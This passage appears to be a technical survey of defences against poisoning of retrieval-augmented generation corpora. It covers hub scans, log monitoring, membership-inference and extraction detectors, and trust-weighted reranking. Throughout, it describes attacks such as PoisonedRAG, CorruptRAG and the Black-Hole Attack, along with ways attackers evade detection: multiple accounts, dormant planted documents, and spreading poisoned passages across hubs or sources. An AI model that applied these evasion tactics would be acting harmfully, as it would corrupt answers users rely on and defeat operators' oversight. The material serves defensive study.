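Habler and colleagues tested this with ten malicious hubs, each aimed at one subject, and 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all subjects. When limited to ten alerts, a scan of the whole collection found none of the malicious hubs because all ten alerts were for harmless ones. The malicious hubs still ranked above nearly all ordinary documents, with an AUROC of 0.995. A scan using only queries on the targeted subject found all ten malicious hubs.

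That scan started from the right subject, which an operator would not know in advance, and scanning every subject multiplies the alerts. One of the image collections has 101 subjects, so ten alerts for each would total 1,010, about a fifth of the collection.

Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from separate scans. They also ran Cisco's scanner on 100,000 documents, mostly about finance and medicine, and it found every planted hub with or without separate scans. They attribute this to queries on different subjects pointing in broadly similar directions in the embedding space, so a document that moves close to one subject usually moves closer to the others too. The approaches also raise alerts differently. If the number of alerts is fixed, harmless hubs can displace malicious ones from the list. Pathak and Sharma's own method avoids this by flagging every document above a threshold.

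In Zhang and colleagues' results, whether a malicious hub stands out depends on how narrowly the attacker targets it. Hubs targeting a cluster of similar captions ranked first for all of those captions, but also for 8.6% of unrelated ones. That is roughly 2,150 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. Hubs targeting captions that contain a particular word ranked first for 28.6% of their targets and 0.2% of captions overall. That is about 50 captions, so such a hub would be hidden among the natural ones.

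### Legitimate documents with high counts

Pathak and Sharma apply the count before a document becomes searchable. Their system counts how many of 5,571 test queries would return the new document in their top ten, and holds it for review if the number is above a threshold. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of random documents, which made it roughly four queries. The check adds about 3% to the time needed to add a document, and stops a hub from doing damage before the next full scan.

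| Type of document | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Planted hubs | 100% |
| Natural hubs (the most-retrieved 1%) | 86.2% |
| Overviews and definitions | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |

Overviews and definitions are flagged no more often than random documents, so broad content alone does not trigger the check. The method measures only how many queries a document appears for, so it also flags natural hubs. A company's staff handbook could have a high count for harmless reasons, either because it answers many questions or because its embedding happens to lie near the centre.

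An operator needs other information to separate these documents from planted ones. In the Cisco blog post announcing the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend searching flagged documents for malicious content. Pathak and Sharma suggest checking where each document came from. Deleting everything with a high count would remove some of the documents the system uses most.

### Attacks that counting misses

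A passage aimed at one question has a low retrieval count by design. If the scan's queries do not include that question or a similar one, the count may be zero. In the seven-document example above, a passage with one appearance would have a z-score of about −5.3, well below normal. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both target specific questions, and Pathak and Sharma exclude such attacks from their method's scope.

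Li and colleagues' tests show that a PoisonedRAG-style attack produces few retrievals to count. They planted ten advertisements for each of 100 target questions. At least one advertisement reached the top ten results for every target question, but for no more than 0.2% of ordinary queries.

An attacker can also spread the attack across many hubs. The total number of places in the results is fixed, so each hub then appears less often. With 10,000 queries and *k* = 20, ten hubs could each appear for every query, but 1,000 hubs could average no more than 200 appearances each. The hubs also raise the level that counts as normal. In Habler and colleagues' tests, the z-score separated planted hubs perfectly from other documents when the hubs made up at most 2% of the collection. At 30%, the average AUROC across five collections fell to 0.82, and to 0.62 for computer code. *Coverage Is Not Containment*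 (2026) concludes that checks on incoming documents are not enough against coordinated poisoning. Pathak and Sharma add a monitor for groups of new documents that gather in one region while each stays below the threshold.

The choice of test queries also affects which hubs a scan finds. Li and colleagues found that users' questions lie in a somewhat different region of the embedding space from documents, probably because questions share a typical form. In their tests, Habler and colleagues took all their scan queries from documents and cluster centres. Such a scan could rarely retrieve a hub placed among the questions, even if users' questions retrieve it often. Including real queries from the system's logs in the scan would reduce this gap.

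### Reducing hubness instead

Some methods change the similarity scores or the embeddings so that hubs lose their advantage. Querybank normalisation lowers an item's score if the item is also close to many queries in a stored bank of typical ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the universal hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions without this method and 0% with it. Accuracy without an attack rose from 48.4% to 49.9%. But hubs aimed at a cluster of captions still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets. The operator must also recalculate the adjustment whenever the collection changes. With a faster version, the universal hub reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% with the full version.

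Li and colleagues tested four other methods against the Black-Hole Attack. The ranges cover HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. The last column gives the share of the original top ten that each method kept when there was no attack.

| Method | What it does | Top-ten places held by malicious vectors | Original results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81–94% | 100% |
| ZN | gives every dimension the same average and spread | 65–83% | 86–90% |
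| CL2 | subtracts the average vector, then equalises lengths | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | recomputes the embeddings to spread them more evenly | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| TCPR | removes from each query the part that points to the centre of its results | 0.1% | 1–2% |

ZN kept the most original results but gave little protection, and TCPR stopped the attack by replacing almost every result. CL2 is the best compromise, but it still changed between a quarter and two-fifths of the results. The last column may overstate the harm, because a different result is not always worse, and querybank normalisation improved accuracy by changing results. But a method that keeps only 1–2% of the original top ten has almost certainly lost most of the relevant passages.

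Li and colleagues' counting filter did much less harm. On unpoisoned collections it removed about 0.1% of vectors and kept more than 99% of the original results. Under attack, it cut the share of result places held by malicious vectors to about 1% on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, but only to 32% on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Natural Questions having more natural hubs, which made the malicious vectors harder to tell apart from legitimate ones. The filter also failed against some other versions of the attack, and the extra searches it needs become impractical on very large collections.

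## What query and retrieval logs can show over time

A hub scan counts how often the retriever returns each document at one point in time, so it will usually miss a passage that targets a single question. A log of real use records results over time, so if someone poisons the collection, the operator can compare the results from before and after. The log may also contain the attacker's own test questions.

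Researchers seem to have tested almost none of these signals against RAG poisoning itself. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on other machine-learning services and from attacks that steal data from RAG systems.

### What to record

| Field | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Query text and embedding | What subjects do people ask about, and does this query nearly repeat an earlier one? |
| Time | Did a change start before or after someone added a document? |
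| Account | Does a pattern come from one person or from many? |
| Retrieved documents, with ranks and hashes | Which documents took the places, and has anyone altered their text? |
| Similarity scores | By how much did a document beat the ones below it? |
| Source and date added | Is one source gaining places, and how new are its documents? |

In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping most of the retrieval fields. The hash helps detect an attacker's edits to an existing page, which change the hash but not the page's identifier. The log also needs protection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) proposes an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

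### Comparing the questions with an earlier period

The query distribution is the way a system's questions are spread over subjects in a given period. An operator can compare it with a reference period in four steps:

1. Cluster the embeddings of the reference period's queries, for example with k-means, and fix the cluster centres.
2. Assign each new query to the nearest centre.
3. Calculate each cluster's share of the queries in both periods.
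4. Measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over clusters of new share × ln(new share ÷ reference share).

Suppose a company's help system has four clusters:

| Subject | Reference share | This week's share | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 40% | 38% | −0.0195 |
| Leave | 30% | 28% | −0.0193 |
| Expenses | 20% | 19% | −0.0097 |
| Payroll | 10% | 15% | +0.0608 |

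The divergence is 0.012, and the last column shows that payroll questions caused it. Whether that is large depends on the number of queries. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average divergence of about (clusters − 1) ÷ (2 × new queries), provided the reference period is long enough for its shares to be reliable. With 1,000 queries this week, that average is 0.0015, well below the observed 0.012, but with only 100 queries it is 0.015, so chance could explain the shift.

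A cluster with no queries in the reference period would make the formula divide by zero, so the operator should add a small amount to every count. A query on a new subject still goes to the nearest old cluster, so the operator should also record each query's distance from the centre of its cluster. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar outlier score for spotting unusual queries.

This comparison detects changes in what people ask, and poisoning a collection doesn't change what other people ask. It could reveal an attacker only through the attacker's own queries, which are usually too few to detect. If an attacker adds 50 payroll questions to a week with 10,000 others, payroll's share rises from 10% to 10.4%, and the divergence is 0.00011, less than chance alone would produce on average.

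News events cause much larger shifts. If OpenAI replaced its chief executive, questions about the company's leadership would surge within hours. The account field helps distinguish news from a simple probe, because news brings questions from many accounts and the probe brings them from one. Because news causes such large shifts, the comparison is more useful as background for the other signals than as an alarm. There appears to be no published test of it against RAG poisoning.

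### Repeated test questions from one account

An attacker who has planted a passage may want to know whether the system retrieves it. In Kumar and Sahaym's threat model, the attacker can query the system as a user and learn whether a document reached the generator. The attacker might ask the target question, read the answer, edit the passage and ask again, which would leave a series of near-identical queries in the query log.

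The idea of looking for such series comes from defences for image classifiers. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a classifier by sending it many images and recording the labels it returns. For each new image, the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same client that received the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it tests whether they follow a bell curve. Ordinary users' distances roughly do, but when an attacker makes new images by altering old ones in fixed steps, the distances cluster around a few values.

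On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120–130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. Full attacks used about 100,000 queries. But on a road-sign model, a setting strict enough to catch every attack raised many false alarms when an ordinary client sent successive pictures of the same sign, as a car approaching it would.

Later attacks avoided the pattern. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA's assumption fits attacks that mix real images with synthetic ones. *ES Attack* (2020) used only synthetic images, and PRADA detected none of the 300,000 images the study checked.

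PRADA also examines each client separately, so an attacker can avoid detection by using enough accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all clients. It reduces each image to a small set of hashes taken from different parts of it, and nearly identical images share many of these hashes. The attacks tested search for a slightly altered image that a classifier mislabels, which typically takes thousands of queries. Blacklight detected most of these attacks after two to six queries. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded.

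*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an earlier system that also kept a history of queries. In Blacklight's comparison, the earlier system detected under 2% of an attack's queries, partly because it cleared its history after each detection.

These results may not carry over to RAG. Li and colleagues tested only images and left text to future work. Blacklight works because ordinary users rarely send nearly identical images, but thousands of people may ask "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" in the same words. One person may also rephrase a question several times because the answers are poor. A stricter similarity threshold would reduce false alarms from such repetition but miss more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection for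 defences of this kind.

A RAG attacker also needs far fewer queries, because one question is enough to test whether a planted passage changes the answer. Suppose an operator investigates any account that sends five near-identical questions in a day. An attacker who wants 30 tests could stay under that limit by sending four a day from one account for eight days, or by splitting them across eight accounts on the same day.

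Combining log fields could make the signal more specific. For example, the operator of a company archive could look for an employee who adds a document and then repeatedly asks a question that retrieves it. An honest author might do the same to check that a new page works, so this pattern would justify reviewing the document but not accusing the employee. There seems to be no published test of repeated-query detection against RAG poisoning.

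### Queries that test for a document or copy the collection

Researchers have tested detectors for membership inference, a closely related attack on RAG systems in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular document is in the collection. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game in which a coin flip decides whether the document is included, and the attacker must guess the result from the system's answer. An attacker who checks on a planted passage is trying to learn much the same thing about their own text.

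Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a detector called Mirabel. It flags a query that is unusually close to one document. Mirabel sets aside the highest similarity and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the query's similarities to all the other documents. If the similarities follow a bell curve, the highest of *n* values should rarely exceed

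threshold = μ + σ√(2 ln *n*) + 2.97σ ÷ √(2 ln *n*)

where 2.97 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 10,000 documents, a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.40 + 0.215 + 0.035, or 0.65. If the best match scores 0.80, Mirabel removes that document from the results and passes on the rest.

Choi and colleagues compared Mirabel with GPT-4o, which judged each query by its wording. The table shows the share of attack queries about documents in the collection that each method caught, over three scientific and medical collections:

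| Attack | GPT-4o | Mirabel |
|---|---|---|
| Gives half the document and asks for the rest | 96–97% | 93–100% |
| Hides words in the document and asks for them | 98–99% | 99–100% |
| Asks 30 natural questions that the document answers | 0–2% | 67–93% |

The natural questions come from *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), whose method imitates ordinary users. GPT-4o detected almost nothing suspicious in their wording, but Mirabel still picked up a signal from their closeness to one document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reduces the number of questions to five, far too few for a detector like PRADA, which starts checking only after 100 queries.

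Mirabel's false alarms are a bigger problem than its 5% setting suggests. The published accuracy and detection rates imply that it flagged up to 31% of the other queries, including ordinary questions and attacks on absent documents. If that rate held and 1% of a system's queries were attacks, 1,000 queries would include ten attacks and produce about 307 false alarms.

A false alarm does little harm when it only hides one document. With five retrieved passages, the share of answers containing the correct text fell from 27.2% to 25.3% on Natural Questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, another question set. Using the same alarms to block accounts would do much more harm.

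Choi and colleagues did not test Mirabel on poisoned passages. It would probably flag PoisonedRAG's passages, because they open with the target question, but it would do so no matter who asked that question. The flag could therefore point to a suspicious passage without identifying who planted it. Mirabel would also hide only one of the five passages.

A search of the logs for near-identical queries would miss extraction attacks, which try to copy the whole collection. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the attacker needs diverse queries to reach parts not yet copied.

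*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, a system that looks for extraction in the answers instead. It adds random marker strings to the retrieved passages and stops any answer that contains one. An attacker could tell the generator to leave the markers out, so CanaryRAG also runs a second version of each query that asks for them. If too few appear in the second answer, it treats this as a sign that they are being suppressed.

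CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary extraction attempts and 94–96% of those designed to avoid it. Without the second version, detection of the evasive attempts fell to 52% and 23%. It flagged at most 0.15% of honest queries. This low rate depends on a clear rule that answers to honest queries should not contain markers. A poisoning attacker's test question also produces an ordinary answer without markers, so CanaryRAG would not detect it. Xie and colleagues leave attacks on the collection outside their scope.

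### A rise in one source's share

A source's share is the fraction of all results retrieved in a period that come from its documents. A system that handles 2,000 queries a week and retrieves five results for each (*k* = 5) returns 10,000 results a week. If a source usually supplies 100 of them and suddenly supplies 300, its share has risen from 1% to 3%, which may be a sign that someone is flooding the collection through that source.

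A source's share of results can also rise because people ask different questions. Suppose an accounting firm's website supplies 60% of the results for payroll questions and none for other subjects. If payroll questions rise from 10% to 15% of all queries, the website's share rises from 6% to 9%, although nobody has changed the collection. The operator can correct for this by calculating the source's share within each subject and weighting the subjects by their reference shares. The corrected share is still 0.60 × 10%, or 6%.

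Measuring each source's share of results within a subject also makes small attacks easier to see. If five poisoned passages from one source fill the results for a question that four people ask in a week, they take 20 of the 10,000 places, or 0.2%. In a cluster of 40 similar questions, they take 20 of 200 places, or 10%. Smaller clusters would raise that share further, but each would contain fewer queries, so shares would vary more by chance. An attacker can also cut the rise in each source's share to a fifth by spreading the passages over five sources.

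Legitimate sources also gain places in the retrieved results, for example when a department publishes a new manual. The signal is more informative if the operator checks whether the gain came from new, edited or unchanged documents. There seems to be no published test of source-share monitoring against RAG poisoning.

### New documents that win established questions

The log shows which documents the system usually retrieves for a common question, and with what scores. Suppose it has retrieved the same five documents for a question about sick pay for three months, with scores between 0.78 and 0.84. If a document added on Tuesday ranks first on Wednesday with a score of 0.93, the operator has a reason to read it. That reason is stronger if several new documents from one source enter the results together.

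A genuine change in the sick-pay policy would look the same in the logs, and the new document should then outrank the old one. The operator therefore needs a person or a trusted record to confirm the change. Automatically holding back every document that newly outranks another would keep outdated answers in place.

An attacker can also plant a document early and wait, so that it no longer counts as new when the system starts retrieving it. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, proposes watching for a sudden rise in retrievals of a dormant document, but did not test this because it requires a system in long-term use. Monitoring for new documents outranking older ones on established questions also appears to lack a published test.

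Thornton did test a related measure, called query pattern differential, against RAG poisoning. It compares how often the retriever returns a document for sensitive questions, such as how to bypass a login, and for ordinary ones:

differential = sensitive retrieval rate ÷ (sensitive rate + ordinary rate)

A document returned for 90% of sensitive questions and 10% of ordinary ones scores 0.9. Thornton reports that this score was the strongest signal tested across a security forum and Wikipedia, but calls the detection work exploratory.

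The differential can miss planted documents that are retrieved for almost every question. In Thornton's larger Wikipedia test, the planted documents appeared for every target question but also for an average of 92–100% of the ordinary ones, which gives a differential of only 0.50–0.52. A plain retrieval count would reveal these documents better. A legitimate page about recovering a lost password could also score close to 1.

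All these signals are harder to use for rarely asked questions. If people ask a question once a month, three months of logs contain only three earlier results. A poisoned passage may mislead someone the first time it appears in the logs.

### Fixed test questions on a schedule

An operator can fill this gap by having the system run a fixed list of questions every night, save the retrieved documents and answers, and compare them with the previous run. The list can include questions that users rarely ask, and it stays the same when news events change what users ask about.

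The Jaccard index, used above to compare words, can also compare lists of documents. If one of five documents changes, the two lists share four of six distinct documents, for an index of 0.67. If all five change, the index is 0. Comparing documents is more reliable than comparing answers, since a generator may word the same answer differently each time. The operator should also record changes to the retriever, because a new embedding model could alter every list at once.

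Many changes will be harmless. *Re:CAP* (2026) notes that large production systems continually re-index their collections as people add, edit and withdraw documents, and that private systems typically have no labels showing which documents are relevant to each query. Without labels, software can detect that a result has changed but not whether it has got worse, so a person must read the new document. This limits how many questions the list can hold.

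The list also covers only its own questions and close variants. PoisonedRAG's passages rarely appear for questions other than the ones they target, so a random list would probably miss them. It makes more sense to choose questions where a false answer would do serious harm, such as those about bank details, drug doses or security procedures. The operator should keep the list secret from people who can add documents, so that they can't avoid the listed questions. No published study appears to have tested scheduled test questions against RAG poisoning either.

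### Attacks without a trace, and the cost of keeping logs

Operators can detect probing only if the attacker queries the live system. PoisonedRAG and the tuned attack by Chang and colleagues don't require this, and Thornton avoided it by tuning the planted documents with a stand-in for the target's embedding model. An operator who finds no suspicious queries therefore can't conclude that the collection has no poisoned documents. Signals based on retrieved documents still work against these attacks, because a poisoned passage must appear in the results to have any effect.

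Logs also create a privacy risk. Employees may ask about an illness, a pay dispute or a colleague's conduct, and a log with account names records who asked. *LogCDM* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in computer logs, recommends the same access controls and retention limits for monitoring as for the raw logs. It also warns that automated alarms can create false confidence.

Deleting logs early makes it harder to keep a long reference period, but the signals don't all need the same data. For source shares and the query distribution, the operator can keep weekly totals for each subject and source without account names. Scheduled test questions contain no user data. Only probing detection needs individual queries linked to accounts, and the operator can delete those sooner. Blacklight's design, for example, clears its record every day or two, though a patient attacker could then spread the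 probing queries over a longer period.

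## Ranking trusted sources above others at the same distance

A ranking rule that considers the source can work from the first question, whereas logs usually reveal a poisoned passage only after the system has retrieved it, and perhaps after someone has acted on the answer. The simplest such rule ranks an internal passage above an external one when both are the same distance from the question. Internal sources are those whose authors the operator controls or has vetted, and all others are external.

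Exact ties are rare, so the operator must also decide how much closer an external passage has to be before it outranks a trusted one. A small margin gives little protection against an attacker who can tune the text, while a large one shuts out legitimate external passages.

### Why the trusted passage comes first

A passage is useful if it is both relevant to the question and sound, meaning that what it states is correct. Write *s* for its similarity to the question and *o* for its source. By the rules of probability,

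P(relevant and sound) = P(relevant, given *s* and *o*) × P(sound, given relevant, *s* and *o*)

Two independence assumptions simplify this:

- Among passages with the same similarity, the source has no bearing on relevance. The first factor is then a function of similarity alone, *r*(*s*).
- Among passages from the same source, similarity and relevance have no bearing on soundness. The second factor is then a function of the source alone, *t*(*o*).

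The usefulness of a passage is then

usefulness = *r*(*s*) × *t*(*o*)

Suppose an internal and an external passage have the same similarity, which gives each a 60% chance of being relevant. If internal passages are sound 95% of the time and external ones 40%, their usefulness is 0.57 and 0.24. At equal similarity *r*(*s*) is the same for both, so the more trusted passage wins whatever its value. At different similarities the external passage should win only if

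*r*(external similarity) ÷ *r*(internal similarity) > *t*(internal) ÷ *t*(external)

Search engines have long multiplied scores in this way. *Towards a Relevance Posterior in Neural Information Access* (Parry, Lionis and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking as a combination of how well a document matches the query and a prior, which is a score the document has regardless of the query. PageRank, which rates web pages by the links pointing to them, is a familiar prior, and a trust weight is another.

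### Where the independence assumptions fail

Relevance and factuality are correlated even when nobody is attacking the system. In *A Study of Factuality, Objectivity and Relevance*, Lioma, Larsen and colleagues (2016) used a classifier to estimate how factual some 227,000 documents were, then compared the estimates with human judgements of relevance. Across groups of documents sorted by estimated factuality, the rank correlation between factuality and relevance was 0.83 for news and government documents and 0.92 for web pages. If a retriever's scores already partly reflect factuality, adding a separate trust weight counts it twice.

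Parry and colleagues added a learned quality score to the scores of two retrievers. With BM25, a standard keyword method, nDCG on one set of test questions rose from 0.471 to between 0.493 and 0.500. With SPLADE, a neural model that adds related terms to queries and documents, it fell from 0.720 to between 0.639 and 0.671. They suggest that SPLADE's scores already contained part of the quality signal, which would mean that part was counted twice. They also combined the two scores without rescaling them, so a poorly chosen weight may explain some of the loss.

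An attacker breaks the second assumption more seriously. Because the attacker controls similarity, the soundness of external passages can fall as their similarity rises. Suppose 1% of 10,000 external passages on a subject are poisoned, and half of the poisoned passages have a similarity above 0.90, compared with 0.5% of the honest ones. About 50 poisoned and 50 honest passages then score above 0.90, so a passage in that range has about a 50% chance of being poisoned, compared with 1% for a random external passage.

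An unusually close match from an untrusted source may be a sign of manipulation. *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends flagging queries whose top result scores far above the rest. This catches only careless attackers, since a poisoned passage needs to be just slightly closer to the query than the legitimate ones.

Preferring internal passages to external ones at equal similarity is still justified despite this failure, because it requires only that internal passages with that similarity are sound more often. If attackers can write only to external sources, the difference in soundness grows as similarity rises, so the case for preferring internal passages is strongest among the closest matches. The preference still depends on the first assumption. For a question about another country's tax law, an internal passage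 may be less likely to be relevant than an external one with the same score.

### How much closer an external passage must be

Most rules for using trust effectively set how much more similar to the query an external passage must be to outrank an internal one. The table compares six settings, and its last two columns show this margin when the internal passage's similarity is 0.30 or 0.80.

| Rule | When the external passage wins | Extra needed at 0.30 | Extra needed at 0.80 |
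|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply internal scores by 0.95 and external ones by 0.40 | similarity more than 2.375 times as high | 0.41 | 1.10, which is impossible |
| Multiply by 1.00 and 0.95 | similarity more than 1.053 times as high | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Add 0.06 to internal scores | similarity more than 0.06 higher | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Prefer internal passages within 0.02 | similarity more than 0.02 higher | 0.02 | 0.02 |
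| Use external passages only if no internal one reaches 0.70 | the internal search fails | none | no amount is enough |
| Reserve three of five places for internal passages and two for external ones | it beats the other external passages | none for the two external places | none for the two external places |

### Multiplying by a trust weight

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each passage's similarity by a weight for its type of source, with 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers and 0.40 for user-generated content. They chose these weights by judgement for a small collection of health documents and do not claim they are optimal.

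Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so an external passage with a weight of 0.40 cannot score above 0.40. An internal passage with a weight of 0.95 exceeds that score when its similarity is above about 0.42 (0.40 ÷ 0.95), and it then ranks above every external passage, including a perfect match.

In the two-number example at the start, the passage about Tim Cook taking over at Apple had a similarity of 0.60 to the question about OpenAI's chief executive, and the passage about Sam Altman had 0.96. If the Apple passage is internal and the Altman passage is external, their weighted scores are 0.57 and 0.384, so the barely relevant passage ranks first. Five such internal passages would push the correct answer out of the top five.

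The derivation does not imply this result, because it multiplies trust by the probability of relevance, and a cosine of 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance that the passage is relevant. If passages at 0.60 are relevant 2% of the time and passages at 0.96 are relevant 90% of the time, the internal passage scores 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 and the external one scores 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, so the external passage ranks higher with the same trust weights.

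An operator who keeps raw cosines can calculate the weights from the margin they want. If external passages should need an extra *m* to outrank internal ones at a typical similarity *s*, the external weight should be *s* ÷ (*s* + *m*) times the internal one. For a margin of 0.05 at 0.80, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or 0.94. Even this small difference in weights ranks an internal passage at 0.80 above any external passage below 0.85.

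### Adding a trust bonus

A bonus raises the score of trusted passages by a fixed amount, so the margin is the same at every level of similarity. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the formula

score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. An external passage wins if its extra similarity exceeds

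α × (internal trust − external trust) ÷ (1 − α)

With trust values of 0.95 and 0.40 and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.061. At α = 0.6, the setting Li and Chen chose, it is 0.825. They give each document its own trust score instead of using fixed values for source types, so the margin in their system varies between pairs of documents. They found that setting α too high brought in less relevant trusted documents and slightly reduced the share of correct answers.

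Adding a bonus to a raw cosine is a different rule from the product in the derivation. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, log *r*(*s*) + log *t*(*o*), but Parry and colleagues point out that adding two scores reproduces the product only when each is calibrated as the logarithm of the right probability.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives provenance a weight of 0.45, consistency 0.35 and relevance only 0.20, because attackers optimise for relevance. If each component runs from 0 to 1, an internal passage with a provenance score of 0.95 leads an external one with 0.40 by 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. The external passage cannot close that gap on relevance alone, which contributes at most 0.20, but it can outrank the internal passage on consistency, which contributes up to 0.35. An attacker could raise consistency by planting several passages that agree with one another,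 so the low weight on relevance partly moves the problem to consistency.

### Whether any margin is right

To be useful, the margin must be larger than the lead an attacker can gain over an internal passage that answers the question. It must also be smaller than an external passage's lead over irrelevant internal ones when only the external passage answers the question.

Suppose the relevant internal passage scores 0.65 and an attacker's passage can reach 0.97. The margin must then exceed 0.32 for the internal passage to rank first. On another question, an honest external passage scores 0.85 and the best internal one, which is irrelevant, scores 0.60, so the margin must be below 0.25 for the external passage to rank first. No single margin meets both conditions. If irrelevant internal passages scored only 0.30, any margin between 0.32 and 0.55 would work.

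Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found this conflict in Aegis, an open-source system that stores text for AI agents to retrieve in later sessions. Aegis adds a trust term to the similarity score. At its original setting, the trust term could overcome a similarity lead of up to 0.175, but plainly worded false statements gained 0.32 by being phrased like the question, and the defence made no detectable difference.

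A stronger setting penalised untrusted text by 0.245, when similarity could contribute at most 0.45 to the score. An untrusted passage then needed about 0.54 more similarity to outrank a trusted one. This stopped much of the poisoned text, but it also excluded all the relevant text in a test where that text came through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this kind of bonus was usable for the similarity scores measured, because the attacker's lead in similarity was about as large as the normal spread between passages.

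That conclusion depends on the collection and the embedding model. An operator can check it by comparing two sets of test questions, one that internal sources answer and one that they do not. The second set shows how large a margin legitimate external passages can overcome. The first set needs harmless test passages phrased like the questions, because ordinary external text would understate an attacker's lead. The attack on Aegis was not tuned against the retriever, so a determined attacker would probably gain more than 0.32.

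### Breaking near-ties

Ranking internal passages above external ones when their distances are within 0.02 of each other does little harm to relevance, because an internal passage can only overtake external passages that are slightly closer to the question. This tie-break helps against unintentional errors on the web and against attackers who don't know how closely the legitimate passages match the question.

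The tie-break fails against an attacker whose passage matches slightly better. In the opening example, the poisoned passage about Tim Cook scored 0.97 and the honest passage 0.96. If the honest passage is internal, the tie-break puts it first. But if the attacker raises the poisoned passage's similarity to 0.99, the poisoned passage ranks first again. A threshold of 0.02 is very small compared with the gain of 0.32 in Karunanidhi's test.

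With two levels of trust, the tie-break is the same as adding 0.02 to the score of each trusted passage. With three levels, comparing passages in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose an untrusted passage scores 0.80, a partly trusted one 0.785 and a fully trusted one 0.77. The partly trusted passage ranks above the untrusted one, and the fully trusted passage ranks above the partly trusted one, because the scores in each pair are within 0.02. But the untrusted passage ranks above the fully trusted one because it leads by 0.03, so no order satisfies all three comparisons. This could easily happen in practice, since tianpan.co recommends three tiers (vetted internal content, contributions from users, and text scraped from third parties).

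Adding a fixed bonus of 0, 0.01 or 0.02 to each passage's score, depending on how trusted its source is, avoids the circular ordering. Grouping scores into bands 0.02 wide and sorting each band by trust also avoids it, but trust then cannot affect the order of passages in different bands, even when their scores are nearly equal, such as 0.799 and 0.801 when one band ends at 0.80.

### Searching internal sources first, or reserving places

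If the system searches internal sources first, it uses external passages only when no internal passage reaches the minimum similarity. With a minimum of 0.70, an internal passage scoring 0.71 excludes an external one scoring 0.99, but if the best internal passage scores 0.69, the system uses the external one. An attacker with access only to external sources cannot change the internal scores, but can target questions that the internal collection doesn't cover.

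Removing low-trust sources altogether is stricter than ranking them lower. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares a filter that removes documents from low-credibility sources before ranking with rules that let credibility influence the ranking score. One rule uses graded credibility scores, and another reduces each source's credibility to 0 or 1. The filter leaves no text for questions that only the removed sources cover.

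Reserving places for internal passages limits the number of external passages instead of lowering their scores. If three of five places are reserved, external passages can take at most two, however closely they match the query. Like a source cap, this guarantees a limit, but it treats all external sources as one group, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more identities. Karunanidhi argues for limits on places instead of score penalties, but has not built such a system.

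The three internal passages also have to be relevant. If none of them answers the question, all the evidence comes from the two external passages, and both may be poisoned. Setting a minimum similarity for internal passages keeps irrelevant ones out but can leave places unfilled. If the operator gives those places to external passages, the limit on external passages no longer applies when internal evidence is scarce. If the operator leaves them empty, the limit holds, but two poisoned passages could still outnumber one internal passage. Legitimate external passages must also compete with poisoned ones for the two external places, and a single CorruptRAG passage there could still present the internal evidence as out of date.

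### Technical traps

Some embedding models give nearly all candidates similar cosine scores. If every candidate scores between 0.70 and 0.85, the closest has only 1.21 times the similarity of the furthest. When similarity is multiplied by a trust weight and two sources' weights differ by more than this ratio, the source with the higher weight always ranks first. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give peer-reviewed papers a weight of 0.95 and established news 0.75, a ratio of 1.27, so every peer-reviewed passage in this band would outrank every news passage.

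The operator can stretch the scores so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

rescaled similarity = (*s* − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

An external passage at 0.85 then has a rescaled similarity of 1, and an internal one at 0.75 has 0.33. With weights of 0.40 and 0.95, the external passage scores 0.40 and ranks above the internal one, which scores 0.32. On the raw scale, the internal passage ranks higher, with 0.71 against 0.34. But a fixed bonus now has a different effect for each question. A bonus of 0.06 on the rescaled scores equals 0.009 of raw cosine when the band is 0.15 wide, and 0.0012 when it is 0.02 wide. Multiplying rescaled similarity by a trust weight also always leaves the lowest candidate with a score of 0, however trusted it is.

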